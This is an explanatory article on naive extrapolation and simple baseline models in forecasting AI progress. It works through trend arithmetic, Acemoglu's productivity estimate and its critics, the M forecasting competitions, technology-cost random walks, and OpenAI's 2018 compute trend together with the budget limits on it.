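# Naive extrapolation and simple baseline models in forecasting AI progress

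## What it means to extrapolate, and what a baseline is

Extrapolation means estimating values outside the observed range by continuing a pattern found within it. In forecasting, the pattern usually comes from data recorded over time, and the estimate is about the future. People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) extrapolate often because measures such as the computing power used for training and scores on standard tests have risen fairly steadily for years, and the field has no agreed theory of how they will change next.

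*Naive extrapolation* continues a past level or trend into the future without examining what produced it. A *baseline model* is a simple forecast, with few parameters, that any more elaborate forecast should have to beat. A single trend line can be both, which is one reason people arguing about AI forecasts so easily repeat themselves without reaching agreement.

### Five numbers, four forecasts

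Suppose somebody measures a quantity once a year and gets 10, 14, 20, 28 and 40. (The series is invented.) What comes next?

If a quantity rose from 10 to 40 in four years, the *no-change forecast* is 40 for every future year. Statisticians call this the naive forecast, without meaning it as a criticism. A *straight line* adds the average yearly change, here (40 − 10)/4 = 7.5. *Constant percentage growth* multiplies by the same factor each year, here the fourth root of 4, or about 1.41, because the quantity quadrupled in four years. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 20 to 40, and constant percentage growth appears as a straight line. Many of the straight lines on AI charts are drawn on this scale and would curve steeply upwards on an ordinary one.

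A *structural model* forecasts a quantity from its assumed causes. Suppose the quantity is spending multiplied by efficiency, and each has doubled every four years, so their product has doubled every two. Suppose the forecaster also knows from the accounts that spending can grow for three more years and must then stay flat, while efficiency keeps improving.

| Forecast | Rule for *h* years ahead | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
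|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Straight line | 40 + 7.5*h* | 47.5 | 62.5 | 115 |
| Constant percentage growth | 40 × 2^(*h*/2) | 56.6 | 113 | 1,280 |
| Structural model | doubles every 2 years until year 3, then every 4 | 56.6 | 113 | 381 |

The highest forecast is 41% above the lowest after one year, a gap that a noisy measurement could hide, and 32 times the lowest after ten years. The last two rows agree exactly for three years and fit the past equally well, so the forecaster can choose between them only by using the accounts, not the five numbers alone. But if the forecaster has misread the accounts and the money lasts six years, the structural forecast for year ten becomes 640 instead of 381.

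Even the simple rules require choosing how much history to use. Nau warns in *Notes on the random walk model* that an average change estimated from past data depends heavily on that choice. Using only the last year's rise of 12, for example, would give a forecast of 160 in year ten rather than 115. Nau adds that the error band around a random-walk forecast (the no-change forecast, with or without an average change added) widens very rapidly as the forecast goes further ahead, while the band around a fitted trend line widens only slowly. The trend line's band is narrow because it is calculated on the assumption that the line is right, so its narrowness is not evidence for the line.

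A *backtest* fits a model to early data only and scores its forecast of the later data. The teaching notes *Simple forecasting models* call this out-of-sample validation and recommend it as a realistic way to compare models. Given only the values 10, 14 and 20, the no-change forecast for the fifth value is 20, the straight line gives 30 and constant percentage growth gives 40, which is correct. This test covers only two years, though, and doesn't show what happens when the money runs out. The textbook section *Some simple forecasting methods* treats rules like these mainly as benchmarks for other methods, but notes that one of them will sometimes be the best forecast available.

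### The quantities on the charts

*Doubling time* is how long a quantity growing at a constant percentage rate takes to double: two years, in the invented series. Training compute, the computing power that goes into making a model, grows much faster than that. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, put its growth for leading models at fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, which means a doubling time of roughly five to six months. (Their review comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. By its own account language models did the primary drafting, and researchers directed, checked and revised the text.)

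*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by gains in how efficiently algorithms use it. If a developer uses five times the compute, and better algorithms need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fifteenfold. Outsiders can estimate training compute from chips and budgets. Efficiency gains are harder to forecast, as Sarma and colleagues note, especially when companies don't publish their techniques.

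A *time horizon* is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A system with a 50% horizon of one hour fails half of the one-hour tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end.

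The research organisation Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). Its zero point is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale, so a model at 150 is 30 points above a model at 120, but it is not "25% better". The ECI therefore has no meaningful doubling time, and the natural simple trend for it is a straight line on an ordinary scale.

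### Acemoglu's 0.7%

A forecaster can also leave out trends and hold the inputs at their present level. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu did roughly this in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used a version of Hulten's theorem, a growth-accounting result in which the economy-wide gain equals the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), an experimental study that reused his formula, lists three of his inputs, and Erdil (2025) gives the fourth in *What AI can currently do is not the story*.

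1. Language models could take over or assist with 19.9% of tasks in the American economy.
2. Automation would pay for itself in only 23% of those cases. This figure comes from research on computer vision, and Acemoglu carried it over to AI in general. It leaves 4.6% of tasks.
3. On those tasks labour costs fall by 27%, an average from early experiments with call-centre workers and with people doing writing tasks.
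4. Labour accounts for 57% of the cost of such tasks, so their total cost falls by about 15%.

Multiplied together, 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 comes to 0.70%. The abstract of the published version has "no more than" 0.66%.

That figure is the rise in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over the whole decade, although Erdil describes it as a rise in economic output. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's estimate for output as 1.1 to 1.6% over ten years. Output can rise by more than productivity because higher productivity attracts investment. The same article puts ordinary American productivity growth since 1947 at about 2% a year, so ten years of AI would add, very roughly, what the economy usually gains in four months. Erdil's reconstruction of the productivity figure gives 0.8%. He rounds the inputs, but most of the difference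 arises because he converts a 15% cost saving into a productivity gain of 1/0.85 − 1 = 17.6% before multiplying.

Acemoglu kept his estimate low partly because firms don't automate every task a machine can do; the machine also has to be cheaper, all costs included. He thought even this estimate might be too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, while later gains would have to come from harder tasks in which the right decision depends on context. He left out gains from entirely new uses of AI because he had no way to estimate them; he told MIT that nobody yet knows what those uses are.

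In a critique published in Epoch AI's newsletter, Ege Erdil calls the result naive extrapolation. He grants that 0.8% is a reasonable estimate for a technology that amounts to "LLMs, but better" (LLMs are the large language models behind chatbots). But he argues that AI in ten years will do many things that present systems cannot do at all, and that most of the economic gain will come from those. He notes that in 2013 Frey and Osborne, in an influential economics paper on which jobs computers could take over, held that what computers could do depended on what a programmer could spell out in rules. Deep learning, in which systems learn from examples, then made the rules unnecessary. He also cites a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do, which has no entry for programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions.

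These examples are good, but they all point the same way. Erdil chose them with hindsight, and Ng's table described AI as it was at the time. Erdil does not reject trend lines altogether. He calls simple extrapolation a well-tested approach in other fields, and he thinks it is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does with some competence. He objects to using it for tasks on which AI now scores near zero, because there is no trend to continue.

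For those he proposes a structural argument from the human brain. The brain shows that some learning algorithm can do the job with resources that developers now mostly have, so the missing part is the algorithm. He supposes that finding it takes somewhere between the computation the field has already used, 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and 10^45 operations, a ceiling he derives from the physical limits on evolution. He treats every tenfold step in between as equally likely. If cumulative computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, the field covers three of those 15 to 19 steps, which gives up to a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this for doubts about the model, then says the chance should be significantly higher than the halved figure because developers have options that evolution lacked. The argument doesn't depend on the present capabilities of AI, but its answer rests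 almost entirely on the assumption that every step is equally likely, for which there is no data.

### The same formula with growth left running

Acemoglu's mistake may have been to hold a level constant. The opposite mistake is to hold a growth rate constant, which can equally be called naive. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* applied both assumptions in the same formula. In its experiment, over 500 professionals did consulting, data-analysis and management tasks. Some had AI help, with 13 different models used across that group. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute than those without, and each additional year of model progress cut the time a task took by about 8%. The study then extended the 8% through the coming decade and took the fifth year as typical, which gives a productivity gain of 1.813/0.92⁵ − 1, or 175%. It also dropped the 23% profitability cut, reasoning that running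 a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wage. The result, 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, is about 20%, or 28 times Acemoglu's figure.

The trend accounts for less than half of that gap. Hulten's theorem, as Acemoglu used it, takes a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. Someone 2.75 times as productive needs 36% of the old time, a saving of 64%, and using 64% in the formula lowers the answer from 20% to about 7%. Restoring the profitability cut as well lowers it to 1.7%. The theorem is an approximation for small changes, so none of these figures is very reliable for changes this large. Whether automation is profitable is a larger source of disagreement here than how fast models improve.

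One weakness of extending the trend is that it relies partly on training compute continuing to grow. The study attributes 56% of the yearly time saving to growth in training compute, though it estimates that share imprecisely. Compute grew about 6.1-fold a year over the sample. At that pace, it would grow more than 8,000-fold in five years and some 70 million-fold in ten, and the study does not cover how this would be funded. The forecast also depends on which trend is extended. On tasks that required several steps with outside tools, the yearly gain was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Grades for work the models did alone rose with compute, but grades for work people did with a model's help stayed at about 4.3 out of 7 regardless of the model.

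Acemoglu's decade runs to 2034, so nobody can yet score either number.

### Stacked assumptions and disputed models

A *best-case assumption* is that every step a forecast depends on will go well and on time. It is easy to make by accident because each step may look likely on its own. If a product depends on ten steps, and each has an independent 90% chance of finishing on schedule, the chance that all ten do is 35%.

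That calculation requires knowing the ten steps and their odds. Under *deep uncertainty*, people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put in it. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes. Forecasts of human-level AI are a fair example. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same event, was 69 years later, in 2116.

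The record of AI forecasting bears on two claims. The first is that extrapolating a trend is risky, because the forecaster may choose the wrong curve or combine several favourable assumptions, the measure may drift away from what people care about, or the causes of the trend may change. The second is that a simple model is often the most robust default when people understand a process poorly, because each extra cause in a model adds another number to guess. Sarma and colleagues find support for both. Trend extrapolation cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau, but it has done reasonably well in related areas such as the growth of computer chips. Modest changes to one input of a brain-based structural model, by contrast, can move its date for human-level AI by decades. Both claims can be true because a trend forecast can be badly wrong and still be closer than the alternatives. A fair test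 therefore has to score it alongside rival forecasts made on the same date.

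## Forecasting contests outside AI

Forecasting researchers have compared the accuracy of different methods for more than forty years, mostly on business and economic data. In a forecasting competition, the organisers publish the early part of many data series, hold back the later part, and score every entrant's forecasts against it. The best-known contests, the M competitions, are named after the researcher Spyros Makridakis. According to *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022), Makridakis and a colleague reported in 1979 that simple models had predicted better than complex ones on 111 series. Commenters published alongside their paper were more disbelieving than curious, and Makridakis responded with contests in which critics could enter their own methods.

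### The M competitions

The first contest (1982) covered 1,001 time series and asked for forecasts up to 18 months ahead. Two of the simplest methods were the no-change forecast, adjusted for the seasons, and exponential smoothing, which forecasts a weighted average of past values, with weights that shrink by a constant factor for each step back in time. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) reports that these two were at least as accurate as all 16 more complex methods, with percentage errors 34% smaller on average. In the second contest (1993), the simple methods had 27% less error than seven rivals, five of which were human experts with background information on the figures. In the third (2000), which covered 3,003 series, the advantage shrank to about 1%. Green and Armstrong presume that contestants had learned by then which methods fail and had stopped entering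 them, which would mean that the gap between simple and complex methods depends partly on which methods are entered.

The fourth contest (2018) had 100,000 series, and one of its aims was to include machine learning, according to Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) in *The M4 Competition*. The software company SAS counts 49 competitors in its summary, *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020). Six entries used machine learning alone, and all six did worse than a plain combination of three simple methods. Only one of the six beat the seasonally adjusted no-change forecast, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*. The winner, by Slawek Smyl, was a hybrid that used exponential smoothing for each series and a neural network to learn patterns from many series at once. The two most accurate entries also got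 their 95% ranges about right, and the organisers knew of no earlier method that had done so.

Machine learning methods won the fifth contest (2020) outright. The data were 42,840 linked series of daily unit sales at Walmart, covering 3,049 products in 10 stores (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). Entrants started with 1,913 days of sales history, plus data on prices, promotions and special events, and had to forecast 28 days of sales. The best entries used neural networks or gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it). *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks* (2023) counts the superiority of these methods over statistical ones among the contest's most important results.

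Only 7.5% of teams in the M5 competition beat the best simple benchmark, which applied exponential smoothing to each product in each store and added up the results, according to Kolassa (2021), *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*. The winner beat this benchmark on 58.5% of series, and on 19.3% the benchmark beat all five top entries. Kolassa gives two reasons to be cautious about the 7.5% figure. Many teams may have lost interest after a first attempt, and Walmart, whose sales they were forecasting, runs few promotions, so smoothing works better there than it would at most retailers. Still, anyone choosing a method in advance would have done well to pick smoothing, unless they had good reason to expect to finish in the top 8% of the field.

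This contest suited flexible models. The individual product-and-store series alone contain about 58 million daily values, and thousands of products share the same weekly pattern and holidays.

### Ninety-seven comparisons

Green and Armstrong also looked beyond the contests and found 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods in 32 papers. In 81 of them, the simple method was more accurate or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods had 27% more error on average. Some of the less accurate complex models were structural. In one comparison of air passenger forecasts, the error from exponential smoothing was 10.8% lower than the average error of ten econometric models, although the econometric models used more information.

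The 27% figure is less reliable than it looks. Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use the forecast can understand it, however many variables it has. An election model that gives equal weight to 27 variables is simple by this definition, and so is an average of several forecasts. Green and Armstrong decided for themselves which methods were simple, and they call the resulting estimate crude. The phrase "more accurate or about as accurate" also counts every tie in favour of simple methods. But they asked repeatedly, over more than two years, for evidence that complexity helps, and found no paper in which the balance of evidence favoured it. The fourth and fifth M competitions have since provided some evidence that complexity helps.

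### Google Flu Trends against last week's figure

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu. Google chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries and trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007. In a test on the following year, its estimates correlated at 0.97 with the official figures. The model then missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak. Google raised the number of variables to about 160, but the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google revised the model twice more and closed it in 2015.

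Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a no-change forecast, which predicts that this week's share of doctor visits for flu will equal the latest official figure, last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the average error was 0.20 percentage points for this rule and 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. The comparison slightly favors the rule because it uses the health agency's final figures, which include revisions made after first publication. With the first published figures, for the weeks where these exist, the average errors were 0.27 and 0.42, and a two-parameter regression on the latest figure alone had an average error of 0.24. An equally simple rule that uses last year's figure for the season had an error of 0.73.

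Jennifer Castle, an Oxford econometrician, concludes that adaptability matters here, rather than simplicity. In Castle (2021), *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, she considers a quantity whose average level suddenly shifts. A model fitted to the old data keeps missing by about the size of the shift until someone refits it. The no-change forecast misses once and then starts from the new level. However, it also carries the random error in the latest value into the forecast, which doubles the error variance. Castle also notes that the no-change forecast cannot work while an epidemic is growing exponentially, and that the winning method in the fourth M competition was highly complex.

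### Why the right model can lose

A rigid model leaves out part of the real pattern, so its forecasts miss in the same direction even when it is refitted to new data. Statisticians call this *bias*. A flexible model can fit the real pattern, but it also fits the noise, so its forecasts would differ from one dataset to the next. This scatter is called *variance*. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

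In an invented example, a quantity starts at 16 in year 1 and rises by 1.5, then 2.5, then 3.5 and so on, reaching 28 in year 5 and 47.5 in year 8. Each yearly measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 4. A forecaster uses the measurements for years 1 to 5 to predict the value in year 8, trying a no-change forecast, a straight line and a parabola, with the line and the parabola fitted by least squares.

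| Forecast | Bias, 5 measurements | Scatter, 5 measurements | Typical error, 5 measurements | Typical error, 15 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −19.5 | 4.0 | 19.9 | 49.7 |
| Straight line | −11.5 | 6.6 | 13.2 | 40.7 |
| Parabola | 0 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 5.7 |

(The typical error is the root-mean-square error. The last column repeats the exercise ten years later, with a forecast for year 18.)

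Although the quantity really does follow a parabola, the parabola is the worst of the three forecasts when fitted to five measurements. Fitting it means estimating the curvature from small variations in five noisy numbers, then extrapolating any mistake three years beyond them. The straight line has the wrong shape but about half the error. With fifteen measurements the order reverses, and the parabola is easily the most accurate. If the measurement error were below about 1.9 instead of 4, the parabola would beat the straight line even with five measurements.

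Google Flu Trends used plenty of search data, but the data covered only a few winters, all with the same seasonal pattern.

### Damped trends

Forecasters can also compromise between extending a trend and ignoring it. A *damped trend* extends it at a fading rate. If the latest value is *y* and the latest trend is *b* per step, the forecast *h* steps ahead is

*y* + *b*(φ + φ² + … + φ^*h*), with φ between 0 and 1.

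Setting φ to 0 gives the no-change forecast, and setting it to 1 gives a straight line. For values in between, each step adds less than the one before, and the total rise never exceeds *b*φ/(1 − φ).

The invented series in the previous section ended at 40 after rising by 7.5 a year on average. With φ = 0.9, the damped forecast is 46.8 after one year, close to the straight line's 47.5, but after ten years it is 84 instead of 115. Damping the percentage growth, by applying the formula to logarithms, lowers the ten-year forecast much more, from 1,280 to 305.

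Damping helps most at long range because an error in the trend grows with each step. Ten steps ahead, it is ten times as large as at one step, or a hundred times in squared error. A damped forecast is somewhat less accurate if the trend continues, but it limits the damage if the forecaster has misjudged the trend or the trend fades. In the third M competition, neural networks were 3.4% less accurate than damped trends. On the flu data, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, set φ to 0.44 using data from before the test period, and the result was only slightly better than predicting no change. But they forecast one week ahead, where damping helps least.

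### Technology costs as a random walk

Technologies often improve for decades, unlike sales and flu cases, which go up and down. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected the yearly costs of 66 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, polyester fibre and beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. They then made the simplest possible trend forecast from each past date and compared it with the actual costs that followed.

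Their model is a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant μ (the drift) plus a random shock with standard deviation *s*. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year raises the starting point for every later year, whereas an ordinary trend line implies that the cost will return to the line. The forecast starts from the latest value and adds the average past yearly change for each year ahead. That average depends only on the first and last values, because the values in between cancel out.

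The expected error has two sources.

1. Over *t* future years, *t* new shocks accumulate. Their variance is *s*²*t*.
2. The forecaster has estimated the drift from *m* past changes, so the estimate has a variance of *s*²/*m*. The forecast adds the drift *t* times, which multiplies this variance by *t*² and gives *s*²*t*²/*m*.

The total expected squared error is *s*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*). If the forecaster must also estimate *s* from the same data, Farmer and Lafond multiply this by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3).

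An AI-like series might have 15 yearly values, double once a year on average, and have an *s* of half a doubling. Fifteen values give 14 changes, so *m* = 14 and the correction is 13/11, or 1.18. For a forecast ten years ahead, *t* + *t*²/*m* is 10 + 100/14 = 17.1. Multiplying by 1.18 gives 20.3, whose square root is 4.5. Multiplying that by *s* gives a typical error of 2.25 doublings, or a factor of 4.8 up or down.

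| Years ahead | Central forecast | Typical error, independent shocks | Typical error, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times today's value | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 times | factor of 2.1 | factor of 2.5 |
| 5 | 32 times | factor of 2.7 | factor of 3.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | factor of 4.8 | factor of 8.0 |

The last column is more realistic. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, the actual squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Their series were too short to estimate this correlation for each technology, so they used one value (0.63) for all of them, a choice they describe as a bias-variance trade-off. With that value, a forecast of a thousandfold rise in ten years has a typical range of roughly 130-fold to 8,200-fold.

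Measuring more often does little to narrow the forecast error, because extra data points don't make up for having too few years of data. Fifteen quarterly values cover only three and a half years, and a ten-year forecast then extends 40 steps ahead. With the same underlying volatility and independent shocks, the typical error rises from a factor of 4.8 with fifteen annual values to about 10 with fifteen quarterly ones.

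Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, usually with only six years of data, and the errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast, which mildly supports damping. Their sample probably makes trends look more dependable than they are, because they chose the 53 improving technologies using the full record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. They dropped 13 others, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose.

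### Experts and models on energy costs

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares experts' past forecasts for six energy technologies, and model forecasts made from various past dates, with the costs observed in 2019. Some of the models used Moore's law, in the general sense that cost falls by a steady percentage each year. Others used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

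The models did better than the experts overall, with ranges that captured the 2019 costs more often and central forecasts that were closer. But for almost all of the technologies, every method underestimated progress. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because policies, social pressure and market forces changed the whole energy sector at once. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, which is hard to justify given that record. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) also describes expert forecasts of technology as often seriously overconfident.

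The researchers acknowledge in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from the research centre CMCC, that their evidence covers a single period and technologies whose costs move together. Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts also erred toward optimism, so a forecaster cannot simply add a standard correction for pessimism.

Experts may be more useful if they assess a technology's characteristics rather than predict its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much customisation it needs. The forecaster then takes the likely rate of cost decline from the record of similar technologies. In a check on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected cost ranges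 overlapped with 83 to 100% of actual costs. The method can work for a technology that has no cost history of its own, and therefore no trend to extrapolate.

### What carries over to AI

The no-change forecast did well on flu figures and, with a seasonal adjustment, in the early M competitions, but it is a poor baseline for most measures of AI progress. Farmer and Lafond's model shows why. It treats each yearly change in the logarithm of a measure as a constant drift μ plus an independent shock with volatility *s*. For a forecast *t* years ahead, ignoring the drift adds *t*²μ² to the expected squared error, while estimating it from *m* past yearly changes adds *s*²*t*²/*m*. Estimating the drift is therefore better once *m* is larger than (*s*/μ)². That takes more than 16 years of data for aluminium, with a drift of 2% a year and a volatility of 8%, but only one yearly change for transistors,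 with a drift of 50% and a volatility of 24%. An AI measure that doubles every year or faster is much more like transistors, so constant growth is usually the better baseline.

A bigger problem is that contests mostly involve forecasts a short way beyond a long record. In the random-walk formula, the error from a misjudged drift is *t*/*m* times the error from new shocks, where *t* is the length of the forecast and *m* is the length of the record. The fifth M competition required forecasts for 28 days after a record of 1,913 days. The ratio is therefore 0.015, so a method could win with almost no skill at judging long trends. For a five-year forecast from a seven-year record, the ratio is 0.71.

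Contests also rank methods over thousands of series, so luck largely averages out. AI has only a handful of series, such as training compute, benchmark scores and time horizons. The same spending drives most of them, so they are likely to speed up or slow down together, much as the energy technologies did. If five AI trends all hold for another year, that is closer to one successful forecast than to five. The method that won in 2020 learned from thousands of related series, so it would have very little data to learn from in AI.

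Forecasters can estimate the likely error of an AI trend forecast from the errors of similar forecasts for other technologies. No single technology in Farmer and Lafond's data had a long enough record to show how far its trend forecasts would miss, but the 53 technologies together did. A forecaster with a short AI series can start from those pooled errors instead of judging the uncertainty by how closely the points fit the line. Whether AI belongs in the same group as transistors and polyester is a matter of judgement, and the main reason to doubt it is feedback.

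The random-walk model assumes that the drift stays constant. If AI systems speed up AI research, the drift will rise, and if money or data run short, it will fall. Farmer and Lafond's technologies also had breaks in their trends, but these were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. However, progress in a technology like polyester doesn't help people improve it further, whereas better computers help people design their successors. Farmer and Lafond cite long-run studies in which computing improved faster than exponentially, so constant growth may be a reasonable approximation only over fifty years or less. A forecaster who expects feedback from AI can add a parameter for it, but with a short record, that parameter is about as hard to estimate as the parabola's curvature was from five measurements.

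## Two forecasts from computing power: the 2018 trend and Biological Anchors

Two forecasts based on training compute are now old enough to check. In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing more than elevenfold a year. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, finished a structural model that used compute to forecast when AI would transform the economy. Training compute has since grown much more slowly than OpenAI's trend but faster than the rates in Cotra's model.

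### Doubling every 3.4 months

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimates how much arithmetic went into training fifteen well-known AI systems. It measures this in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 10^20 operations. AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep learning boom in 2012, was trained on two graphics cards for five to six days. Each card could do 0.00158 petaflop/s, and OpenAI assumed that a third of this capacity went into useful work, so the total is 2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33, or a little under 0.006 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, roughly 300,000 times as much. On the best-fitting line, training computation doubles every 3.4 months, which is a factor of 11.5 a year. From 1959 to 2012, it had doubled about every two years.

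OpenAI aimed to get each estimate right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough when the total rise is 300,000-fold. The selection of systems is a bigger weakness, because OpenAI picked results that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute.

The post also attributes most of the growth to buying more chips, though the chips themselves improved too. Until 2014 most results used one to eight graphics chips. Over the next two years large projects used 10 to 100, and after that new training methods let researchers spread the work over many more. A large company can easily afford to go from two graphics chips to 200. A hundredfold increase is much harder to afford once a single experiment costs $10 million, which is what *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated for AlphaGo Zero.

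OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years, but it did not forecast as far ahead as 2026. It expected cost to limit the trend eventually, and warned that no one can tell from past trends how long they will continue. Carey quotes a bolder forecast from OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, who told a US House committee that OpenAI expected five more years of this growth with existing hardware technology.

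### The line extended to 2026

At OpenAI's rate, the 96 months from May 2018 to May 2026 would contain 28 doublings. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a much lower growth rate, about fivefold a year, for leading language models since 2020.

| Growth rate | Per year | Over eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years (1959 to 2012) | 1.4 times | 16-fold |
| Epoch AI's rate since 2020 | 5 times | 390,000-fold |
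| Doubling every 3.4 months (2012 to 2018) | 11.5 times | 320 million-fold |

OpenAI's rate gives a total about 800 times as high as Epoch AI's. The pre-2012 rate, which a cautious forecaster might have preferred, is far too low.

The fast growth stopped almost as soon as OpenAI had described it, so the middle row doesn't quite match what happened either. A forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), counts less than one doubling of the largest training run between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. The language model GPT-3 (2020) took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, according to Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022). That is just under twice AlphaGo Zero's total.

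The growth rate of compute since then depends on the starting point. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4 (2025), at about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. That is 1,600 times GPT-3, or growth of about 4.2-fold a year. It is 3,100 times AlphaGo Zero, but over a longer period, so the yearly factor is only 2.8. AlphaGo Zero makes a poor starting point because it was an outlier. Lohn and Musser's version of the trend line gives 20,000 petaflop/s-days for the largest model on the day GPT-3 came out. Extending that line back to October 2017 gives about 35, so AlphaGo Zero used more than fifty times as much compute as the trend implied. By Grok 4's release, the line reaches 5.5 billion, about a thousand times what Grok 4 used. Some company may have kept a larger run secret, but it is unlikely that any was a thousand times larger.

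### The budget limit

In July 2018, two months after OpenAI's post, Carey calculated that the trend would soon become unaffordable. If the largest experiment costs *C*, the most anyone will pay is *M*, and the cost rises tenfold every *T* years, then the trend can last at most *T* × log₁₀(*M*/*C*) years.

He put *C* at $10 million. Compute was growing about tenfold a year, while its price fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, which makes *T* 1.1 to 1.4 years. For a private company he set *M* at $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. *M*/*C* is then 2,000, with a logarithm of 3.3, so the trend could last about 3.7 to 4.6 more years. A private company therefore could not pay for Brockman's five years. For the American government he set *M* at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, close to the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. That gives five to six years. Specialised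 chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years.

Lohn and Musser, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), repeated the exercise with cloud prices. At about $450 per petaflop/s-day, the model implied by the trend for the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million to train. After that, the cost of one training run rises as follows:

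| Date on the trend line | A single run costs as much as |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | the National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) |
| May 2023 | the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) |
| October 2024 | a year of the Apollo programme, at the same share of today's GDP ($450 billion) |
| June 2026 | the whole American economy |

Even if a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Chip supply sets a similar limit. Lohn and Musser estimated that by December 2025 a single training run that kept to the trend would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Their chip count was rough, but a tenfold error would move the date by only a year.

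The budget check is useful because it tolerates rough inputs. The date it gives depends on the logarithm of the spending ceiling, so a forecaster can be very wrong about how much a company will pay and still be nearly right about when the trend becomes impossible. But the check gives only the latest date at which a trend can end. Carey called his figures upper bounds, and the largest runs fell behind the trend within three years, at costs of a few million dollars, far below all of his ceilings.

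It also cannot show what will follow. Lohn and Musser correctly suspected that the slowdown had already begun. They expected compute to keep growing more slowly, and progress to depend increasingly on better algorithms and on applications designed for particular problems. They thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as was spent on finding the Higgs boson, and they advised governments to invest in researchers' skills rather than simply outspend rivals on computing power. Compute then grew fivefold a year, which was slower than the old trend but still fast, and Epoch AI still attributes most AI progress to scale. The end of the 3.4-month doubling did not mean that compute would matter much less in the following years.

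### Growth now, and its next ceiling

Most of the fivefold yearly growth in training compute still comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.49-fold, which multiply to about 5.2-fold.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extends its own trends to 2030 and projects a leading machine with two million chips, a hardware cost of $200 billion and a power demand of 9 gigawatts. Carey took the same amount as the most the American government might pay for one experiment, although a supercomputer serves many training runs. Companies can now afford spending that looked like a national emergency programme in 2018. Epoch AI estimates the industry's capital expenditure on AI at close to $1 trillion.

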